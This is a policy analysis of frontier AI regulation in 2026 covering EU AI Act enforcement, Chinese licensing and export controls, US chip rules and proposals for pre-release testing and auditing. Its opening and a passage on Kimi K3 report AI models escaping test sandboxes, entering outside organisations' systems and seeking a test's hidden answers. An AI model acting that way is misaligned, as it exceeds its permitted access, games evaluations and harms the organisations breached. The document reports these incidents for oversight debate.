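The first case arose before the Act's enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to The Next Web, they were looking for the hidden answers to the test they were taking. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to run in a simulation, but a faulty setup at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given Claude access to the real internet (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*).

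*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, quotes officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission before they told the public. This is modest evidence that the Act works. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for a year, both companies had signed the Code, and the Commission's power to fine them was days from taking effect.

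By 9 September, the Commission had sent unnamed developers its first requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen said some other developers had not received requests because officials were already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control. Virkkunen told the panel that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

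Officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek dates the replies to 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

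Nearly four months passed between Anthropic's disclosure and those replies. The slower method has some merit, since the US Commerce Department restricted Fable much faster but never publicly justified its order. But the Commission had options between a letter and a fine. Its rules allow it to demand access to a model, or impose emergency measures, without opening proceedings. Formal proceedings would mainly warn the companies that a fine is possible, and would give officials little new power to find out what happened.

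### Does the Act cover testing?

The Commission has to show that the Act applies before it can fine anyone. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to two provisions that exclude research on models before they reach the market. Article 2(8) puts this work outside the Act's scope, and Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. Some lawyers conclude that a company testing an unreleased model has no duties under the Act.

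A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a compromise. The Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. This reading is strange because risks should be assessed beforehand, yet the duty to assess the risk of an escape would not begin until the model escaped.

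The wording of Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument. As reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, it obliges developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a systemic-risk model. If legislators had meant to exclude everything before release, they would have had little reason to mention development. Bloomberg's sources seem to have this argument in mind when they say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can answer that Article 55 covers only models that meet the Act's definition, and that an unreleased research model does not. On their reading, "development" would refer to further work on a model already on the market.

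A third argument concerns models that a company uses itself. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. So a frontier model that engineers already use to write the company's code might fall under the Act before any customer sees it. The argument is weaker for a model that was only being tested.

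Whether the exemption for unreleased models applies may therefore depend on when each model went on sale in the EU. The Next Web names Sol, OpenAI's flagship, as one of the two models that entered Hugging Face. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when that happened, the exemption would not cover it. The other model and each version of Claude involved would need the same check.

The timing also helps the companies. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026, and both sets of incidents happened before then. The companies would have a good argument against being fined for something they did before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued afterwards, such as a risk assessment that nobody revised. Its question about what the companies have changed since the summer may therefore be the most useful one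 it asked.

If the courts accept the companies' reading, the AI Act will have much the same gap as Britain's voluntary system. Officials will be able to examine a model in great depth once it is on sale, but will need the company's consent to examine it before then.

### How much hold the market gives

The EU has no leading frontier developer of its own, so its influence depends on foreign companies wanting European customers, which so far they do. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that frontier developers had expressed interest in using it as a baseline worldwide. A company that has built a system for reporting incidents to Brussels has little reason not to use it elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have also answered the Commission's requests, and the law now gives them a reason beyond goodwill to continue.

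That influence is weakest over the models a government would most want to examine. As in Britain, threatening to bar a product from the market has no effect if the product is not sold there, as with Mythos 5.1. In the spring the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to rely on Anthropic's offer of access to an earlier Mythos model. Strict enforcement could also encourage developers to release their best models in Europe late, or not at all, though it would be hard to tell whether they did so because of enforcement or because of American security policy.

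Banning a leading model from the EU market would also hurt European companies that had built it into their software. They would lose access at once, while the developer could still sell it elsewhere. Tran cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument that technological dependence can limit the EU's ability to defend its own values. The Commission is more likely to use fines, which leave the service running, but a fast-growing company can afford fines more easily than other penalties.

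Pressure from Washington is another deterrent to enforcement. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports. The fine is evidence that the Commission will sometimes act despite such pressure. But two cases against American AI companies, based on a contested reading of a new law, would be easier for the White House to attack than a competition case that had been argued for years.

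Before August, researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission urging it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. SaferAI has an interest in the matter, since it belongs to a consortium that the AI Office pays for work on weapons risks, but companies do learn what to expect from a regulator's first cases. Touzet wanted officials to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, which is sensible advice for an office this size. Four months in, the Commission has questioned the right companies but has not publicly announced any evaluations, orders or fines under these powers.

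The EU has also shown that it will move its own deadlines. In July it postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 if the systems are built into regulated products. It left the duties on frontier models in place.

The Act would face a harder test if Washington asked a developer to withhold a model from the Commission, as it did with Britain's institute in September. Unlike British law, European law would give the company a reason to refuse, and the company would face a fine of perhaps a billion dollars if it complied with the request. If the White House used export controls instead, the company would have to break either American or European law. It would probably obey American law, because its staff, its computers and most of its investors are in the United States.

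## China's powers over private developers and the spread of downloadable models

Companies in China need government approval before offering a chatbot to the public. Britain and the European Union have no such requirement, and the United States has a similar arrangement with only a few large companies. The Chinese government would be well placed to keep up with frontier AI if that took only legal power.

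### Private companies under a strong state

Private companies lead frontier AI development in China, as they do in the United States. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and backs Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. DeepSeek, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) also train large models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) calls the government's approach to these companies "state steering". Officials can delay a service offered to the public, review a company's cybersecurity, have state-owned enterprises build computing centres, and influence who can use those centres. State funds invest in AI firms, and company law provides for Communist Party branches inside private firms.

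Officials can also undo deals. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. A Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). In July 2026 officials were discussing limits on who may fund AI start-ups and whether to make leaking AI technology a national security offence, according to a Reuters report relayed in *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). Such an offence would presumably make it riskier for researchers to take jobs abroad.

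But The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can compel companies more easily than it can get them to produce frontier models. A nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and slow down, even with plenty of state computing power. No Chinese laboratory has been nationalised yet, so this argument is untested. Still, official policy documents repeatedly address researchers' pay, access to computing and support for private firms, which suggests that officials don't think orders are enough.

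### How registration works

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. A pseudonymous lawyerly guide to its procedure, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, draws on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company typically goes through four steps:

1. It registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
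2. If the product is open to the public, it files again. This time it submits its own safety assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opens test accounts for the CAC's provincial office, so that officials or their contractors can question the model before launch.
4. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, as often as it takes.

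The lawyers contradicted one another on some details and said the procedure kept changing. But *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same double filing, so the basic procedure is probably still the same.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this is registration or licensing. Licensing seems the better word, because officials can withhold their acceptance indefinitely. At first, in 2022, companies only had to report a recommendation algorithm within ten working days after launching it. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, treats the change as a warning to the White House about its own reviews.

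The CAC handles far more models than any Western testing body. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 registered services by the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year, or more than four a week. Britain's institute took about two years to test 30 models, so the CAC's checks can't be anywhere near as deep. Even so, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and might reserve the full procedure for riskier models.

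The procedure applies only to services offered to the public, so a developer can train a model and use it for its own research before officials see it. Some companies may launch abroad first while they wait for approval at home.

### What the tests look for

A national standard, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets out what companies should check before they file. It took effect on 1 November 2025. A company has to sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Before any filtering, at least 90% of the model's sampled output has to be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

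According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website and a weaker source, to pass, a model must refuse at least 95% of 300 forbidden questions and may refuse at most 5% of 300 legitimate ones. The second requirement is a good idea because a company could otherwise pass with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

An earlier version of these rules covered bias, copyright, leaks of personal data, and how to answer questions about China's political system and history. Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected officials to care most about content.

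Controlling content and assessing catastrophic risk require different tests. A content test samples a model's ordinary answers, while a test for dangerous abilities has to find the most a model can do for a skilled and determined user, which is why Britain's testers remove many of the safeguards first. A model that refuses every forbidden question about Chinese history could still be able to break into a hospital's network, and one that meets a 90% pass mark could still give working instructions for a biological weapon in the other 10% of its answers.

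The state gets some of its expertise from the developers themselves. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the standard, alongside universities and government bodies. China's regulator can refuse approval, but it may still face the pacing problem. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

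### Frontier safety since 2025

China has started to address the graver risks, so far mostly through guidance. In February 2025 a group of universities and laboratories launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. That September a national standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction but does not set a test that models have to pass. In early November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

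Developers have changed their models faster than officials have written standards. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, the trained parameters people need to run a model themselves. A proposed export ban on hacking tools, announced in October, gave the companies a strong reason to be careful. The proposal can't fully explain their caution, because Z.AI had already reviewed GLM-5.3 for security before publishing it in August, and had warned organisations about flaws in their systems.

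Removing hacking material from the training data works better for a downloadable model than teaching it to refuse, because users can undo that training. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called the method a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". One reason to try it was that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's institute, though it did not try to attack anyone else's website.

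### Beijing's draft export controls

Registration governs what people in China can use. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed to govern what leaves the country as well, by adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. ChinaTalk explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

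- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or use.

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, and only four had reached the second, including Kimi K3. The third is vague enough to cover almost any well-known model. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban some exports outright, including technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure.

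These controls would not apply to access to a model through a website or app. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry has also promised automatic licences for some open-source exports. So Beijing apparently wants to supervise open release without ending it. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

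Under the part of the announcement that took effect immediately, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies while the ministries decide what to license. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The ministries are sensibly collecting information before they settle the restrictions, whereas the US Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos first and negotiated afterwards. It is still unclear exactly which activities a company must register.

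### Models nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable in June because the model ran on servers the company controlled. A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anyone who has the file can run it offline and retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what these users ask or cut off their access. A government can punish the company that published the model, but that does not remove the copies people already have.

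Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the commission that advises Congress on China, found in March that Qwen had become the largest model family on Hugging Face. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The CAC's power to approve DeepSeek's chatbot in China would not have protected those organisations.

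Half a year remains a reasonable estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate from January that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Seven months is at the upper end of the lag that Britain's institute found for open models on cyber tasks. When Kimi K3 came out in July, independent evaluators ranked it behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on several combined benchmarks, according to AKE's *China* (2026). That ranking is out of date because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models.

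A lag of that length limits what any government can achieve by restricting a closed model. The restriction can keep a dangerous ability from most people for perhaps six months, which helps if defenders use the time to repair software, as Anthropic's partners have been doing with Mythos. After that, an open model may offer the same ability to everyone. Customers may switch to open models even before then. Z.AI released GLM 5.2 the day after the Commerce Department restricted Fable, and its founder publicly lamented the restriction. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price, but R Street opposes restricting open models, and one percentage point means little without knowing the test.

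In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the US government's pre-release review should cover open models too. Reviewers could then warn an American developer in time to change its model, but if a Chinese developer does not take part, American testers would get its model on the same day as everyone else.

### American companies and Chinese models

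On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the US House, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American use of Chinese models. They looked closely at three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families, and Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool, Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

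All three said they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the unit of text that companies charge for). It also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that 60% of its American traffic in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

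The chairs warn that the OpenRouter figure could badly understate the use of Chinese models, because it leaves out companies that run the models on their own computers. It could also overstate their market share, because it leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Airbnb said in July that its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models. The figure shows that Chinese models are popular with developers who choose among competing models, but it doesn't measure how much of the economy depends on them.

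The report makes 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists several restrictions among them:

- Ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work.
- Remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Stop companies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them.

The chairs also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing and federal agencies as customers. Developers in the programme could lawfully train on the output of American frontier models. Uren likes the idea but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against it, since it would help competitors imitate their products.

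Uren finds the report vague about security. Its warning about risks that ordinary evaluations might miss could apply to any model. A more concrete worry is that Chinese law obliges companies to assist intelligence agencies. According to War on the Rocks, users are putting code and business plans into systems that China's security services can access. That is a good reason to avoid a service hosted in China, but a poor argument against running a downloaded model on an American server, because the server does not have to send anything to the model's developer.

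Some of the best-known objections predate the report and apply only partly to it. In July Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that an outright ban on freely available models could violate the First Amendment, and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security said that action against them might hurt start-ups. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that both preferred procurement rules. Much of what the chairs then proposed consists of such rules, but the recommendation on critical infrastructure goes further because it covers private companies that may have no federal contract.

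Enforcing even the procurement rules would require people who can trace a model's origins when the seller has not disclosed them. Anysphere, Cursor's parent company, released its model before saying that it was built on Kimi, a Chinese model (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). If federal contractors write software with Cursor, officials would have to decide whether a Chinese model retrained by an American company still counts as Chinese, and then find out which contractors use one.

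### Reaching foreign developers through their chips

The United States cannot order Moonshot to test a model or keep its weights private, but it can try to limit the chips Moonshot trains on, because American export law still applies to advanced chips after they leave the country.

The controls seem to limit the size of Chinese training runs. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI estimates that the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but a fifth of the old American reporting threshold. Chinese laboratories also favour designs that save computing power by activating only a small part of a model for each task.

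The controls have had a much smaller effect on what the models can do. China has been held to modest training runs, yet it has stayed roughly half a year behind. American officials attribute part of this to cheating. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the White House's science director said in July that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's output) and had trained on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain. A House investigation in April also described sophisticated chip-smuggling networks (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*). These claims come from a rival government, but some cheating could be part of the explanation, along with good engineering. Without the controls, the gap might have closed by now.

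Chinese companies could get around the controls more simply by renting computing power abroad. From October 2023 American rules barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

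The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route in November 2026, three years after the original rule. It now says that such rentals were always illegal, although companies had relied on its earlier guidance. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, 750 of them would need about two years to match China's largest training runs. The limit is therefore low enough to stop Chinese companies from training a frontier model on rented chips, if BIS can enforce it.

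Enforcement depends heavily on the companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them indirectly. An existing data centre must seek permission if it starts serving such customers. The limit applies to a single site or to sites that share work, so a company that rented 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres might stay within it. The company could use those chips to run finished models, but not to train one large model.

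BIS has few resources for checking all this. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave it about $191 million to administer export controls on goods of every kind. The new rule adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so BIS will have to review more applications and monitor more data centres. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so the first real evidence of whether the rule works will come after mid-February 2027.

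## Proposals for compulsory testing before release

No law in Britain, the United States or the European Union requires frontier developers to wait for a government test before releasing a model, as China requires for public chatbots. Several American proposals from 2026 would move toward such a requirement. They differ most in who tests a model, who can stop its release, and what happens when the tester is late.

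### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects employees who disclose safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement, starting in 2028, for a yearly independent audit of whether a company complies with its own safeguards.

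A company subject to all three laws still decides how to test a model and when to release it. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), xAI satisfies SB 53 with a bare document that describes its practices in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires auditors to show "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but its law gives no agency explicit power to define either, and the field is too new to have many accepted standards.

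Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, concludes that only the federal government has the staff and experience to run such a system. OpenAI and Anthropic also want a federal law. Both companies helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, so a federal law built on them would meet less resistance from the industry and would start from requirements the industry had helped to choose.

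### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* came out on 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary review. It proposes a compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models' abilities and safeguards before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

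Publication would give the recommendations some force. A company that ignored a serious warning would have to admit it in public, and might later have to defend that decision to a jury. But a company losing customers to a rival might accept that risk.

Congress would also set a time limit for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint does not say who would decide that. With about 30 staff, CAISI might not meet that condition for years.

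OpenAI has an obvious interest in a tester that cannot stop a release and a deadline that places no burden on the company. Its proposal would also override state laws on the same risks and bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation. This ban would hurt developers that decline to take part, including OpenAI's Chinese competitors.

Under the blueprint, outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine how developers use powerful models internally, how well they monitor them, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Unlike a test before release, these assessments would also cover models that a company keeps to itself.

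### Anthropic's proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and calls for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers would have to submit models above a computing threshold to a qualified third party, which would test them for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

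The detailed proposal is weaker than the comparison with aircraft certification suggests. Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would have developers run their own tests and publish a summary when they release a significantly more capable model, and publish a wider risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then review the latest risk report, with access to the unredacted version and to the company's most capable models. But no release would have to wait for that review, whereas the FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. At the recent pace, three new models could take the lead between one risk report and the next.

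The framework is stricter about what happens afterwards. It lists four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's finds a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

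An agency could respond with fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic leaves open whether the agency could impose these measures itself or would have to sue. The agency could act only on the listed violations and would have to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic had an interest in restricting the agency's power this way, since the Pentagon had blacklisted it earlier in the year.

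Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The framework's rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds are a fair answer to the charge where start-ups are concerned. Compliance would also not protect a company from being sued under state law, and a company would not add that provision to help itself.

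Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

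Under that bill, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not have taken Fable offline with a letter in June. He would have had to show a judge evidence of imminent catastrophe, and a jailbreak that found a few software flaws would almost certainly not have qualified.

The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should do this only in exchange for a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, which the October bill did not provide. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants and promised to revise the part on state laws. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable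 and Troubling* that a bill in circulation shows what a company is asking for. That seems right, since lawmakers tend to bargain down from an opening offer.

Bullock was less critical, calling the bill reasonable but weaker than its main rival in Congress because it gives officials almost no power to write detailed rules and much less power to shut down a model. He added that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they expected a president to abuse them against a disfavoured company (quoted in thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

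### Licensed verifiers

The rival bill began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws and Trahan wanted more oversight, and each got some of what they wanted.

The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a scheme in which CAISI would license private "independent verification organizations". Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one to check whether the company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. In return, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Saxena reports that the override would have reached beyond safety, for example to a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their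 training data.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework so far but identified a central gap. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire a verifier or for withholding records, but it was unclear what would happen if the verifier found the safeguards inadequate.

The FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's safety provisions in July, partly fills that gap. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days, while a final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with new findings. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer can demand a hearing and then go to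 court.

These procedures would have suited the Fable case well. Under them, Lutnick could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but he would have had to give Anthropic his reasons and defend them.

The bill's standard for judging safeguards is more doubtful. A verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion a year to the economy and has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is only $1 billion, so the model passes easily, even though few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. The verifier, a private firm, would also have to estimate all of these numbers itself.

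The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. This is the wrong way round, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. As of October, the bill would probably have covered no Chinese model.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of revisions that would let stronger state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The revisions would also let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards before a catastrophe was imminent. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

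| Design | Who tests | Who can stop a release | If the tester is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | The developer | Nobody in advance | No release waits for a test |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Only the developer | The developer can release anyway |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, then an evaluator | An agency or a court | The developer is in violation and may face a ban on further releases |
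| Anthropic's October bill | The developer, then a registered evaluator | A federal judge | No release waits for a test |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The developer, then a licensed verifier | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | No release waits for a test |

Only OpenAI's blueprint would require a developer to wait for someone else's test before releasing a model, but it also allows the developer to end the wait and go ahead. Under the proposals that would allow officials to stop a model, this would mostly happen after its release.

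Two other proposals, the American AI Security Act and a plan from Representative Pramila Jayapal, are closer to compulsory testing in the ordinary sense. The act provides for review by the National Security Agency. Jayapal's plan would have high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities and let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns. It would also require AI companies to obtain federal charters, with approval by Congress for those worth $1 billion or more, which makes the plan much harder to pass.

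Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop a model. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. It would probably not have applied to the breach of Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, because that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

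### The case for private auditors

Most of these designs rely on private firms because few people expect the government to hire enough testers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that private auditors would keep the public from having to depend entirely on the government's expertise, capacity and agility. They want auditors to have access to confidential information and to examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models. They also want the audits to be continuous, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

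Several of the paper's co-authors work at organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that assess frontier models and would gain customers from such a law. They acknowledge, however, that the top two of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. At the first level, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. If a law required audits now, a determined company could therefore deceive the auditors.

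The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, developed a more ambitious version of the idea, which they call regulatory markets. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that can show they will achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that fail.

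The FRONTIER Act follows this plan closely. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the approach, argues that it can keep pace with the science because Congress does not have to write a testing method into law. This is an advantage because a verifier can replace an outdated test in a week, while an agency might need months to amend a regulation.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies choose and pay the firms that audit them. Bullock expects the Illinois law to lower auditing standards as auditors compete to cause their clients the least inconvenience. Only the chance of a lawsuit after something goes wrong would discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves models without scrutiny. The June draft of the federal bill would have weakened even this deterrent by making verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited.

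In a regulatory market, officials are supposed to solve this by withdrawing the licences of bad verifiers. The FRONTIER Act lets them do so when a model the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. But the failures that matter here are rare. Suppose lax checking leaves each client with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A verifier with five such clients would work for 20 years, on average, before a catastrophe exposed it. To catch it sooner, officials have to repeat some of its tests, so they need their own testers.

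The small number of customers makes the problem worse. A verifier with five clients loses a fifth of its income if it offends one of them, whereas an accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one.

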